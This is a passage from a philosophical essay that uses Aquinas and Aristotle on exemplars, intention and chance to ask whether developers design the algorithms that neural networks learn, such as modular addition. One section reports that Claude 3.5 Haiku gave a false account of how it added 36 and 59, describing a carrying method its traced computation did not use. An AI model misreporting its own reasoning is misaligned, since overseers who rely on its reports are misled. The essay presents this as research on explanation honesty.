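McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of a single abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

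The exact theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. The method works because 91 is 7 × 13. It can't split a prime number such as 59 or 113 into smaller factors.

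In the approximate version, each clue narrows the answer only to a group of numbers that lie close together on a particular dial. A unit responds when the answer is in its group. Other units use dials with the numbers in a different order, so their groups overlap with the first in only a few places, and enough of these rough clues together identify one answer. McCracken and colleagues proved that, under a simplified model of the units, a fairly small number of randomly chosen frequencies is very likely to be enough. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found the predicted pattern in transformers of both types and in simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers.

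They explain what they mean by an abstract algorithm with an example from ordinary programming. Breadth-first search explores a network of connected points by visiting all the neighbours of a point, then all of their neighbours, and so on. One programmer may store the points still to be visited in a linked list and another in a queue. The compiled programs will look quite different, but both carry out breadth-first search.

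Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that the two kinds of transformer do not differ even at the more detailed level. They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In both, the signals reaching the first block of units formed the same filled disc, the pattern for the Pizza. They found the same similarity across hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

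If they are right, Nanda and colleagues correctly identified the circles and the frequencies but misdescribed a step in the middle of the calculation. Their tests did not rule this out, because a network that takes midpoints and doubles the angle also produces scores that peak at the right answer.

How many forms these networks have therefore depends partly on how finely we describe them. Two chairs made from one drawing may have different joints, and whether they have the same form depends on whether the drawing was meant to specify the joints. The networks' developers had no such drawing, but McCracken and colleagues did expect networks to use the exact theorem whenever the modulus could be factored. The networks often learned one frequency that fitted the factors and others that did not. The researchers arrived at the approximate version by trying to explain this.

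### How far a specification fixes the result

Nanda and colleagues repeated their main experiment four times with the same specification and different random starting weights. Each network learned to add with angles, but with its own set of frequencies.

| Run | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Repeat 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Repeat 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Repeat 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
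| Repeat 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the starting weights can have this effect. It studies a simpler network without attention, in which each unit's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. During training the frequencies compete within the unit, and the one that begins strongest and best aligned grows exponentially faster than the others until it is the only one left. The paper compares this to a lottery. Its network had 512 units for only 11 possible frequencies, and every frequency won in at least one unit, so the starting weights decided only which unit got which frequency. A network like Nanda's, by contrast, ends up with just a few frequencies, and these can be entirely different from one run to the next.

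McCracken and colleagues found that a network with one layer of units and fixed inputs uses every available frequency. Adding another layer, or letting training adjust the embeddings, cuts the number to a handful. They say they do not know why. So a developer can make a choice that reliably changes the algorithm without anyone understanding the connection.

Other features are similar across studies. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies in which networks that learned modular addition arranged the numbers in a circle. This conflicts with a general theory of how networks sort inputs into classes, which predicts that the 113 possible answers would spread out evenly in 112 dimensions, whereas a circle needs only two. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports wave-like features and trigonometric identities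 even in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

These results suggest that the task itself determines much of the solution's form. Addition on a dial has a circular structure, and a network pushed toward a simple solution tends to find one that uses it. In a sense the developers supplied this structure, because it is present in the examples, but they supplied it as a list of correct sums. It took research to discover that networks would learn a circular representation from that list.

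Multiplication shows how hard it can be to discover the method a network has learned. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier researchers had full access to the specification and every weight of networks that multiply modulo a prime, but found only a dense jumble of frequencies. This suggested a less intelligible method than the one for addition. The jumble appeared because they used a mathematical tool suited to addition. The right tool shows that a transformer that multiplies modulo 113 converts multiplication into addition. For example, modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, multiplying them means adding two and three. The result is the fifth power, 5, which equals 12 modulo 7.

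For modular addition, then, different parts of the specification settle different features of the result:

| Feature of the trained network | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Which answers count as correct | The examples and the loss |
| Whether it works on new pairs or only memorises | Mainly the amount of data and the weight decay |
| Whether it arranges numbers in circles | No explicit instruction, though many set-ups lead to it |
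| How it combines the two positions | The architecture, though researchers disagree about how much difference attention makes |
| Which frequencies it uses | The random starting weights |

A developer might object that she settles the last row too. Starting weights usually come from a random number generator, and if she records the generator's starting number, or seed, she can run the same program again on the same machine and expect the same frequencies. In that sense, her choices determine everything about the network. But she cannot work out the frequencies from them without carrying out the training or something equivalent, so she has fixed which algorithm will result without knowing which one it is. Whether a result that depends on a random start should count as chance depends on what Aquinas means by chance.

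### Addition in a language model

A language model is a network trained to predict text, and its developers usually have no particular interest in how it does addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. They built a substitute for parts of the model from easier-to-interpret pieces called features, and traced which features affected which others as the model answered a question. They then checked some of these connections by changing the corresponding activity in the real model.

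Researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 using two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but when the researchers traced the model's activity during this longer exchange, they found no sign of that method and saw the same two pathways as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through a separate effect of training.

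The same feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic, although no developer decided that it should be used there. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. Volume 0 would have appeared in 1959, so volume 36 belongs to 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998.

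Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), give a different account for three other language models. They found that these models represent numbers along a helix, a curve like a coiled spring, and propose that the models add using a version of the Clock. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a position on a helix combines a place on a circle with a height, somewhat as Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a last digit with a rough size. But they concern different models, and the modular addition networks show that two good descriptions can easily differ on the intermediate steps.

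Explanations of language models are also much less complete than explanations of small networks. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Their account of 36 + 59 is good evidence that those two pathways exist, but it doesn't rule out others.

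### "Grown" systems

People who develop these systems often describe them in terms of growth. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei repeats his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's saying that generative AI systems are grown more than they are built. Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, write that "simple, human-designed training algorithms" produce complicated mechanisms, just as evolution follows simple principles and produces intricate organisms.

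The comparison is right about the division of labour, which is much like that between Suárez's forester and nature. But the forester has seen oaks before and can predict the shape of the leaves. Nanda and colleagues could not have predicted which frequencies their network would use, and the developers of Claude 3.5 Haiku had no earlier specimen to show them how it would add numbers.

The comparison can also make developers sound more passive than they are. They design the architecture in full, which rules out some algorithms. A network with constant attention can't use attention to multiply, whatever data it learns from. Developers can also change the specification and train again if they dislike the result. Zhong and colleagues did this many times to see what would change.

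### Written accounts of desired behaviour

Companies that make language models write down how they want the models to behave and train them towards that description. OpenAI published the first version of its document, the Model Spec, in May 2024 and has revised it repeatedly since. Early versions set out a chain of command, a ranking of whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict.

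Anthropic calls its document a constitution. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* says its principles aim for models that are "helpful, honest and harmless". In the method Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Later, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and training favours the kind it chooses.

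In this method, the principles affect the weights through judgments about answers. They can make an honest answer more likely than a dishonest one, but they do not specify which features form during training or how those features connect. Even a long document of this kind might leave the learned algorithm as unspecified as the list of correct sums did.

Naming values specifies more than listing approved answers. Somebody who values honesty will be honest in situations that no list covers, so a model that had only memorised the right response to each training example would not have the value, even if it passed every test based on those examples. The instruction "add any two numbers" rules out memorisation in the same way. But many procedures can add any two numbers, and as far as anyone knows, many could produce honest answers too.

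For example, the model's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 was false, and a requirement of honesty surely covers that explanation. Developers could train the model to give a different one, but if they could see only its answers, they couldn't tell an accurate explanation from a merely plausible one. Lindsey and colleagues could tell the difference because they had already traced the calculation.

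## Whether a general intention supplies a specific form

A researcher who trains a network to add modulo 113 intends only that it add, but the trained network does this by placing numbers on a few particular circles. In the second article of *Question Three*, Aquinas considers what happens to such details when an agent intends only something general. He is writing about God, but he states the principle for any agent, and it gives the best textual support for denying that developers supply the exemplar of a learned algorithm.

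### The man who wants a triangle

Aquinas argues against an account of creation in which God acts through his intellect but intends only "creature in general". In this account, God first produced one intelligence, a purely spiritual being. That intelligence produced a soul, a world and another intelligence, and the process continued until there were many kinds of things. God would have a single idea, common to all creatures. The idea proper to each kind would exist only in the secondary causes, the created beings further down the series.

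Aquinas replies that if an agent intends only one thing, whatever else comes with it is outside his intention. He imagines someone who wants to make something triangular and does not care whether it is large or small. The finished triangle must have some size, but its maker did not intend that size. Similarly, if nature intended to generate only an animal, whether the offspring was a man or a horse would be outside nature's intention. And if God intended only creatures in general, all the differences between creatures would arise by chance.

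Aquinas rejects this conclusion for a reason that applies only to God. He argues that a thing's relation to God, the first cause, comes before its relation to any secondary cause, so the differences between creatures cannot be accidental to God and essential to the secondary causes. They can be accidental to a secondary cause and essential to God, since God foresees and arranges things that are chance events to us. He concludes that God has an idea proper to each thing.

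Aquinas is convinced that the variety of creatures is no accident, and infers that God's intention was specific. Developers are not the first cause of anything, so it would not be absurd if many features of their networks were outside their intention. In their case, we can start from the fact that their intention was general and infer that the specific result was accidental to it.

*God's Ideas* contains a related argument. A general intends above all the order of his army, and God intends above all the order of the universe. But nobody can conceive a whole without a proper conception of each of its parts, as a builder must have of the parts of a house. The military example is slightly awkward, because a real general leaves the placing of individual soldiers to his officers. Still, the officers have plans, so somebody intends each soldier's position, whereas developers leave the weights to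 gradient descent, which has no plans.

### The argument about developers

Applied to neural networks, the principle gives an argument that Aquinas himself never made:

1. Developers intend only some setting of the weights that scores well.
2. Whatever specifies a general intention from outside is accidental to that intention.
3. What imitates a form by accident does not have that form as its exemplar.

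Therefore, developers supply an exemplar of the general kind, such as "adder", and no exemplar of the learned algorithm.

Premise 2 comes from the triangle passage, and premise 3 comes from the example of the painter who produces a likeness of someone he did not mean to paint. Premise 3 matters only when somebody already had the form in mind, because otherwise the algorithm had nothing to imitate. Nanda and colleagues, for example, already knew the trigonometric identities that their network turned out to use.

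### Intending whatever works

A developer might object to premise 1 that she intended more than a score. She wanted the network to use whatever procedure would add correctly, and it does, so she got what she intended. Similarly, a man who orders the soup of the day without asking what it is gets what he ordered when lentil soup arrives.

This shows that the algorithm satisfies her intention, but not that she had its form in mind, and Aquinas ties intention to what the agent has in mind. *Summa Contra Gentiles, Book III. Of Providence* gives the example of a man who eats poison, believing it is honey. He meant to eat what was in front of him, and he did, but eating poison was outside his intention because the stuff did not have the specific nature he thought it had. The developer made no such mistake, since her network does add correctly. But correct addition was all she had in mind, so any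 more specific nature was outside her intention, as the poison was outside his.

In the same book, Aquinas says that the entire likeness of the result exists beforehand in the mind of an agent who acts by intellect. A developer who intends "whatever adds correctly" does not thereby have a likeness of the Clock in mind, just as a diner who orders "soup of the day" does not thereby have a likeness of lentils in mind. The diner can leave the details to a cook who was thinking of lentils, but the developer has no one else to supply the specific form.

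Aquinas's account of the will supports the same answer. In Question 14 of the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*, he observes that the same knowledge can lead to opposite results, so a craftsman's knowledge produces a definite effect only when his will chooses one of them. A developer can choose the Clock rather than the Pizza only if she has thought of them as alternatives.

The word "only" in premise 1 is easier to attack. A network can score well on its training examples by memorising them, but Nanda and colleagues wanted one that could add pairs it had never seen, so they already intended something more specific than a low training loss. Other developers intend much more. Suppose someone who has read about the Pizza algorithm wants a network that takes midpoints, and holds attention constant to get one. Premise 1 is false of her, because she has a form in mind and chooses the architecture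 to produce it. The argument therefore does not show that she lacks an exemplar of that procedure, though it still applies to the frequencies, which she has not thought about.

Premise 1 is therefore a factual claim that holds for some developers and not others. It seems true of the people who first trained networks to add, and of the developers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, who were training the model to predict text when its addition pathways formed.

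### What one idea of a house covers

Premise 2 is too broad. The man who wants a triangle gets a shape whose angles add up to 180 degrees, whether or not he has heard of the theorem. He did not specify the angle sum, but it seems wrong to treat it like the triangle's size, because any triangle has that sum by being a triangle.

Aquinas allows for such features in the seventh article of *Question Three*, where he asks whether God has ideas of accidents, features a thing has in addition to being the kind of thing it is. Some of them, which he calls proper accidents, are caused by what the thing is and never exist apart from it. They come into being with the thing, by the same operation, so they need no idea of their own. An architect, for example, has one form for a house and everything that belongs to it as a house, such as its square shape. Other accidents need a separate operation and therefore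 a separate idea, as when a man becomes a grammarian, which does not happen merely by his becoming a man.

This limits premise 2 to features that do not follow from the general kind. Arranging numbers in circles does not follow from being an adder, because a network can also add with a memorised table, and many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves. But circles might follow from some narrower kind, such as a small transformer that learns modular addition under pressure to keep its weights small. McCracken and colleagues found evidence for a common algorithm, which makes this plausible. A developer who intended that narrower kind could then say that her idea covered the circles, as the idea of a triangle covers the angle sum.

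Aquinas's example helps her less than it first appears to. Being square does not follow from being a house, since people also build round ones. He presumably means that the architect has designed a square house, in which case the architect has thought about its shape. The article is also mainly about how many ideas God has, and God knows everything that follows from what he makes. The passage shows that a maker needs no second exemplar for proper accidents, but not that a maker who is unaware of them has an exemplar of them.

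The angle sum is the better case for the developer, because it is contained in the definition of what was intended, and anyone who thinks hard enough about triangles can work it out. The circles depend on what happens during training, and researchers discovered them by examining trained networks. If the circles are proper accidents at all, they belong to something that nobody yet understood well enough to intend as such.

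*God's Ideas* draws the distinction by when the house acquires a feature. The craftsman makes all the accidents that the house has from the beginning through the form of the house, and he needs other forms only for what he adds once it is built, such as pictures. This version seems more favorable to developers, because a network has its algorithm from the moment it can add. But Aquinas is writing about features that the craftsman makes. Knots in the beams are also there from the beginning, though no craftsman made them by thinking of a house, so the timing alone doesn't show that developers made the algorithm through their general intention.

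### The shape of the house and the grain of the wood

Aquinas addresses things like the knots in *Question Two*, also from *De Veritate*, where he says that a builder knows by his art "house in general, but not this house or that house". The builder produces only the form, and nature has already prepared the matter. Such a form is universal, since many things can have it, and matter makes one house a different individual from the next. So the builder needs his senses to know this particular house.

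Unlike the builder, God causes the matter as well as the form, so he knows individuals through his own art. According to *Question 14*, the craftsman's knowledge would also extend to individuals if it produced the whole thing and not just its form.

This suggests a further objection to premise 2. Every human maker has only a general idea of what he makes. If that meant a developer had no exemplar, carpenters would have none either. But Aquinas thinks that carpenters and builders have exemplars. In *Divine Providence does not Exclude Fortune and Chance*, a later chapter of the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, he even argues that the intention of a particular cause, such as a carpenter, cannot extend to everything that may happen.

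The objection treats two kinds of generality as one. A carpenter who plans a round table with three legs knows what sort of table he will make, though not which individual table. In *Question Two*, Aquinas says that our intellect has proper knowledge of things when it knows their specific characters, even though it does not know individuals. By this standard, the carpenter has proper knowledge of his table. The developer who is thinking only of "an adder" is more like a carpenter thinking only of "furniture".

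A learned algorithm is also universal in the way that forms are, rather than something that makes one individual differ from another. If the researcher copies the trained weights to a second computer, both networks have the same algorithm. Aquinas's doctrine about individuals therefore does not excuse a maker from knowing the algorithm.

Some details of the algorithm resemble the grain of a house's wood more than the house's shape. The frequencies vary from one network to another, as the grain varies between houses built from the same drawing, and one set of frequencies works about as well as another. They also originate in the material, which here is the random starting weights.

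Comparing the network's frequencies to a table's grain is imperfect, because the network calculates with its frequencies, whereas most tables would hold a plate equally well with a different grain. The comparison fails completely for the procedure as a whole. The procedure explains how the network adds, so it belongs to the network's form, as shape belongs to the form of a house. But an architect decides on the shape of a house, while usually nobody decides on the procedure. The procedure comes neither from a plan nor ready-made from the material.

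Living things provide closer parallels. Aquinas says in *Question Two* that the sun helps to produce plants of every sort, and that a germinating force in the seed or the ground directs this action toward a particular plant. If the sun could know itself, it would know the plant only in a general way, unless it also knew the plant's proper causes. The training examples and the loss influence a network in a similarly general way, since several procedures are compatible with them. The architecture and the starting weights narrow down which procedure the network learns.

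Developers have a better claim than the sun, because they choose the architecture and can print out every starting weight. But they can have these causes without knowing the effect through them. Aquinas remarks in the same article that we do not know a house through its wood and stones as we know it through the form in the architect's mind. A developer with the full list of starting weights is like someone looking at the wood and stones.

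In *Question Three*, Aquinas also treats the mule as a separate species halfway between the horse and the ass. He thinks that the male's generative power cannot bring the female's material to the perfection of his own species, so it produces something close to it. The biology is obsolete, but the example shows that he accepted a specific form that neither parent had, and he does not credit either parent with an exemplar of it. The mule's form comes from an active power and a material that does not quite suit it, much as the Pizza comes from a task that requires multiplication and an architecture that makes multiplication difficult.

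### Accident and chance

Many separate training runs produce circles, and this regularity might seem to count against premise 3. Aristotle observes in *Physics* that chance never causes what happens always or for the most part, so it may be wrong to say that the circles resemble anything by accident.

A result can be accidental to an intention without happening by chance. Aquinas gives the example of a man who drinks wine for its sweetness and gets drunk. He did not aim to get drunk, but drunkenness regularly follows from drinking wine, so it is not a chance event. In the Latin text of the triangle passage in *Question Three*, what falls outside the agent's intention is only *quasi casuale*, "as it were" by chance. Premise 3 requires just that the likeness be outside the maker's intention, and a likeness can be outside it even if it regularly results.

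A developer could challenge this answer by citing Aquinas's remark elsewhere that it is foolish to claim that someone intends a thing but does not will what always or frequently comes with it. Taken at face value, this would mean that the drinker wills his drunkenness, and that a developer wills the circles if her set-up regularly produces them. Shortly afterwards, however, Aquinas denies that it is bad luck when a man gets his feet wet every time he goes to a muddy place, "even though he did not intend it".

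The remarks are easier to reconcile if the first concerns people who know what to expect. Somebody who has seen many adding networks may accept the circles as part of what she sets out to produce, but the first person to train one could not have done so. Even so, accepting a regular consequence does not amount to using it as a model. A man who drinks wine knowing that it will make him drunk is not trying to match a pattern of drunkenness that he has in mind.

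The frequencies are a better candidate for chance. With 113 numbers there are 56 different frequencies, which give 3,819,816 possible sets of five. The five runs that Nanda and colleagues reported each produced a different set. No particular set occurs always or for the most part.

A developer who records the seed can make the same set appear every time, but Aristotle's account of luck suggests that this does not remove the element of chance. In his example, a man goes to the market to buy something and happens to meet a person he had been hoping to find. Both trips had definite causes, but the meeting was still lucky. Aquinas adds in *Question Three* that an event may be due to chance in relation to its immediate agent, but never in relation to an agent who knows everything beforehand.

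For Aquinas, chance is relative to what an agent knows and intends, and is compatible with a fixed chain of causes. The frequencies are a matter of chance to a developer who has fixed the seed but cannot foresee the result. If she runs the program again with the same seed, she knows what to expect, so they are no longer a matter of chance to her.

### The painter and the sponge

Training connects the developer's aim to the learned procedure by constantly testing the network and changing it until it passes. The argument so far has left out this connection. An ancient story about a painter shows what such a test can contribute.

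The Roman writer Pliny, in *Natural History* (translated 1952), tells how Protogenes was painting a panting dog and was satisfied with everything except the foam at its mouth, which looked painted rather than produced by the animal. He rubbed it out several times and changed brushes. Finally he lost his temper and threw a sponge at the spot. The sponge put back the colours he had removed, and the foam looked just as he had wanted. According to Pliny, the dog seemed to be the joint work of art and good fortune.

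Sextus Empiricus, a Sceptic, tells the story about Apelles and a horse in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. The Sceptics suspended judgment on questions they could not settle. They had hoped to find peace of mind by settling these questions, but when they failed and gave up, it followed "as if by chance", as a shadow follows the thing that casts it. Shadows do this reliably, so Sextus's phrase, like Aquinas's *quasi casuale*, can describe a regular result that the agent was not trying to get in that way.

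Protogenes had a look in mind for the foam before he threw the sponge, wanted the picture to have it, and recognised it when it appeared. But he threw the sponge out of anger, so his idea of the foam did not direct the throw. By Aquinas's test for an exemplar, the likeness first came about by chance. Protogenes relied on the idea afterwards, when he left the mark alone after rubbing out all the others.

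Pliny adds that another painter, Nealces, followed this example and deliberately threw a sponge to paint the foam of a horse. This is closer to training, because Nealces wanted the look of foam and used a method he expected to produce it. It seems reasonable to say he had an exemplar of that look, though he could not have predicted where each fleck would land.

A more patient painter might throw the sponge a thousand times, wipe away every failure and keep the best result. Each mark would be a matter of luck, but the final picture would look like foam because he had that look in mind and used it to decide what to keep. A test of success can therefore carry a form from the maker's mind into the product, even when the maker does not direct the individual steps. Gradient descent is connected even more closely to the aim than repeated throwing is, because the errors determine the direction of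 each change.

A test can explain why a product has a feature only if it examines that feature. The painter looks at the foam's appearance, which is what he wanted to reproduce. Developers usually test a network's answers. If a shopper chooses a watch by checking whether it keeps good time, its accuracy is no accident. But her test does not explain whether the watch contains a spring or a quartz crystal, because a watch with either could have passed.

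In the adding network, the test explains why the answers are correct and excludes any procedure that gives wrong ones, just as the shopper's test excludes many bad mechanisms. Something other than the developer's idea determines which of the passing procedures the network learns. Aquinas argues that an agent who is indifferent between several results produces none of them unless something determines him to one. A developer who is content with any working procedure is indifferent in this sense, and the architecture, weight decay and starting weights determine the result.

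If a developer knew how to measure whether a network was using midpoints, she could extend her test by adding that measurement to the loss and rewarding networks that did. The form of that procedure would then guide the training, as the look of foam guided the patient painter. Until she does so, her test supports an exemplar of the network's behaviour but not of its procedure.

### Whether a generic idea is an exemplar

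If premise 2 is limited to features that do not follow from the kind, and all three premises are true, it follows that developers supply no exemplar of the learned algorithm. The claim that they supply an exemplar of the general kind needs separate support, and some of Aquinas's texts count against it.

In the eighth article of *Question Three*, he suggests why Plato might have accepted ideas of species but not of genera, the wider kinds to which species belong. An idea corresponds only to what an agent directly intends, and nature intends to produce human beings, not the form of "animal" in general. On this view, nature does not intend to produce Socrates in particular either. Every birth produces a particular person, but nature's aim is to preserve the species.

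Aquinas disagrees about individuals, because he thinks God's providence extends to each of them. He partly agrees about genera, saying that, strictly speaking, a single idea covers Socrates, his species and his genus, since Socrates the man and Socrates the animal are not two beings. *God's Ideas* explains that a genus has no exemplar distinct from that of a species because nobody makes a genus except in some species. If "adder" is a genus, and the Clock and the Pizza are species of it, a developer who has only "adder" in mind seems to lack the one idea that could serve as an exemplar.

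The third article of *Question Three* adds to the difficulty by holding that, to think of a house as something to be made, a craftsman must consider everything that has to be present together for it to exist. If he considers only its genus, distinguishing features and properties, his knowledge is purely speculative, even though a house is something he could build. A network cannot add without some procedure for adding, and the developer has not considered one.

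Two points support the generic answer. First, when Aquinas discusses genera, he denies that an agent who already has an idea of the species needs another for the genus. He does not directly discuss an agent who has nothing more specific than the genus in mind. Second, he comes closest to that case in the second article, when he discusses an account of creation that he rejects. He grants that on this account God would still have an idea, though only one, common to all creatures. He objects that such an idea would leave the differences between creatures to chance, but he does not deny that it would be an idea. This supports the generic answer only weakly, because he is making a concession within someone else's theory.

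The developer's general idea also does more than a craftsman's idle reflection on what houses are. It guides her choice of training examples and loss function, and through them it explains why the network's answers are correct. It is practical knowledge of what the network must do, but not of what the network must be like inside to do it.

Whether that is enough depends partly on what makes something an adder. If giving the right sums is sufficient, "adder" may already be a species, and the Clock and the Pizza may be different ways of building one, just as a house can be built of timber or brick. The developer's idea would then be an exemplar in a fairly full sense. But Aquinas usually places the form of an artifact in its arrangement and treats its use as an end. By that standard, giving the right sums looks more like the network's end than its form, and the generic answer comes close to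 saying that the developer supplied an end but no exemplar.

### Whether a partial idea is an exemplar

The partial answer has a different difficulty. *God's Ideas* claims that a builder cannot conceive a house without a proper conception of each of its parts, so someone who has planned only the ground floor does not yet have a likeness of the house. She does have a likeness of the ground floor, however, and nothing in the passage prevents that likeness from being an exemplar of the ground floor.

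Aquinas also allows one finished thing to depend on more than one idea. The craftsman makes the house through one form, and later adds the pictures through another. A trained network similarly comes from two operations. Developers first lay out the architecture, for which they have a complete and detailed exemplar. Training then sets the weights, for which there may be no exemplar. This is the strongest version of the partial answer, because it doesn't depend on whether a genus can have an exemplar of its own.

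However, the weights matter more to the network than pictures do to a house, because a house without pictures is still a house, while a network with its random starting weights cannot add. The developers therefore do not completely conceive what makes the network an adder.

In the small case of modular addition, the makers have a complete idea of the architecture, and also of the behaviour they want, since they know the correct answer to every possible sum. Their exemplar is still partial, because it does not include the procedure by which an architecture of that kind produces that behaviour.

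Developers of a translation system have a less complete exemplar. They know the architecture just as well, but there is no finite list of sentences with one correct translation for each, and good translators often disagree. The developers' idea of the behaviour is general and leaves open whether a given joke should keep its wording or its humour. The trained system will handle the joke in some way, usually one that no developer has considered.

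## Skill, experience and understanding gained afterwards

Many makers know less about their products than Aquinas's architect does. People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. They knew which grain to use and that a little of the last batch would start the next one, but they could not have explained what turned grain into alcohol. We still say that they made beer. Perhaps developers who cannot state a learned algorithm are like the brewers, and have a perfectly good kind of knowledge that does not include why their methods work.

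### Knowing that and knowing why

In *Metaphysics* I.1, Aristotle says that experience comes from memory, and art from experience. A person with experience knows that a remedy helped Callias when he had a certain disease, and that it helped Socrates too. A person with the art of medicine has generalized from such cases and knows that the remedy helps everyone of a certain constitution who has the disease, such as bilious people with a burning fever.

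Aristotle admits that in practice experience is no worse than art. A physician has to cure Callias, not mankind, so one who has only the theory will often fail. But he says we still consider people with an art wiser because they know the cause, while people with experience alone know that something works but not why. He adds that only people with an art can teach it.

He ranks master craftsmen above manual workers for the same reason. He compares the workers to lifeless things that act without knowing what they do, as fire does when it burns. The only difference he mentions is that fire acts by its nature and workers act from habit.

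The comparison with fire suits gradient descent, which changes the weights without knowing what they will do together. It is less fair to developers, who chose the procedure and can usually say what it is for. But nobody who supervises a training run understands the resulting algorithm the way the master in Aristotle's workshop understands why each stone goes where it does, which is why the labourer's ignorance does not matter much there.

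*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) draws a similar distinction in discussing what kind of knowledge neural networks produce. It takes the idea of "knowing how" from the twentieth-century philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose example is a witty man who makes good jokes but can give no recipe for them. It contrasts knowing how with "knowledge with a rationale", which rests on a theory that explains why something is so.

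Its best illustration comes from Leibniz. All the peoples known to the ancient Greeks and Romans had seen day turn to night within every twenty-four hours, but this rule fails on Nova Zembla, in the Arctic. An astronomer knows why the rule holds and therefore where it fails. Leibniz compared people who rely only on past cases to physicians who have practice without theory. The paper concludes that deep networks generally produce know-how without a rationale. The people who train these networks can also know how to do something without knowing why it works.

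### What developers can explain

Developers know the reasons for some of what they do. In the yards-to-feet example, each update multiplies the remaining error in the weight by 1 minus eight times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05 the multiplier is 0.6, so the weight starts 2 short of its target of 3, then is 1.2 short, then 0.72. With a rate of 0.125 the multiplier is zero, and a single update brings the weight to exactly 3. With 0.25 it is −1, so the weight jumps back and forth between 1 and 5 forever, and with any higher rate the error grows. Someone who can derive the limit of 0.25 has art, while someone who has only tried a few values and found that 0.05 works has experience.

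The calculation is this easy because there is only one weight and the loss has a simple shape. In a large network, the slope changes in complicated ways during training, and developers usually find a learning rate that works through trial runs.

Developers can also predict a large network's loss from the losses of smaller ones. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as they increase the network's size, its data and the amount of computation, so they can train small networks, fit a curve to their losses and extend the curve to a much larger network. For GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, OpenAI predicted the final loss on a body of computer code using networks trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

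Such a curve has one of Aristotle's marks of art, since it is a general judgment about a class of cases. It lacks the other, because researchers have no agreed explanation for its shape. It is therefore more like the rule about day and night than like astronomy, and it might fail outside the range that developers have tested. Even if developers could forecast the loss perfectly, they still wouldn't know which algorithm the network uses, since two networks can perform equally well by different procedures.

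People keep using other methods only because they work. In 2020 the engineer Noam Shazeer tried several new kinds of unit in transformers and found that some improved the results. He offered no explanation, and jokingly attributed their success to divine benevolence. Many language models now use one of these units, SwiGLU. Amodei makes the broader claim that developers do not understand how their own AI creations work, and calls this "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The example of the brewers suggests that he exaggerates, although they found fermentation in nature, while human beings designed every step of the training process.

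Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, though he offers his view as a working hypothesis. InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, had helped persuade him and many other researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same unit, because almost none of the units in its last layer made sense. He now blames the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made the result look worse than it was. When he retrained the network with more recent architectural improvements, but the same size and data, he found 99–100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret.

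If Cammarata is right, he knows something about the causes of a network's internal order, which is more than experience. But the engineers who introduced the improvements wanted to help deep layers learn and, he says, did not intend to make those layers easier to understand. The explanation came after the practice, as it did in brewing.

Developers do well on Aristotle's test of teaching. They publish textbooks and code, and a student who follows them will get a network that adds. But a person can pass on a recipe without knowing why it works. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* explains that Ryle thought people usually extract the principles of a practice from what skilled people already do, then put them in manuals for beginners. A student can learn from a training manual how to produce a network that adds, even if neither the student nor the developer knows how the network does it.

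Developers therefore have art in some parts of their work and experience in others, but most of both concerns training rather than the procedure inside a large trained network. They know a great deal from experience about what such a network tends to do, but very little about why it does it.

### The physician's reasoning

In *Metaphysics* VII.7, Aristotle's physician reasons from health down to something he can do at once. A developer can reason similarly. Suppose she wants a network that adds pairs of numbers that were not in its training data. She knows from Nanda and colleagues' work that a general method needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so she looks for a way to keep the weights small.

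| | Physician | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Health | Correct answers to new sums |
| What the goal requires | A uniform state of the body | A general method of adding |
| What will bring that about | Warmth | Pressure to keep the weights small |
| What the maker can do now | Rub the patient | Switch on weight decay |

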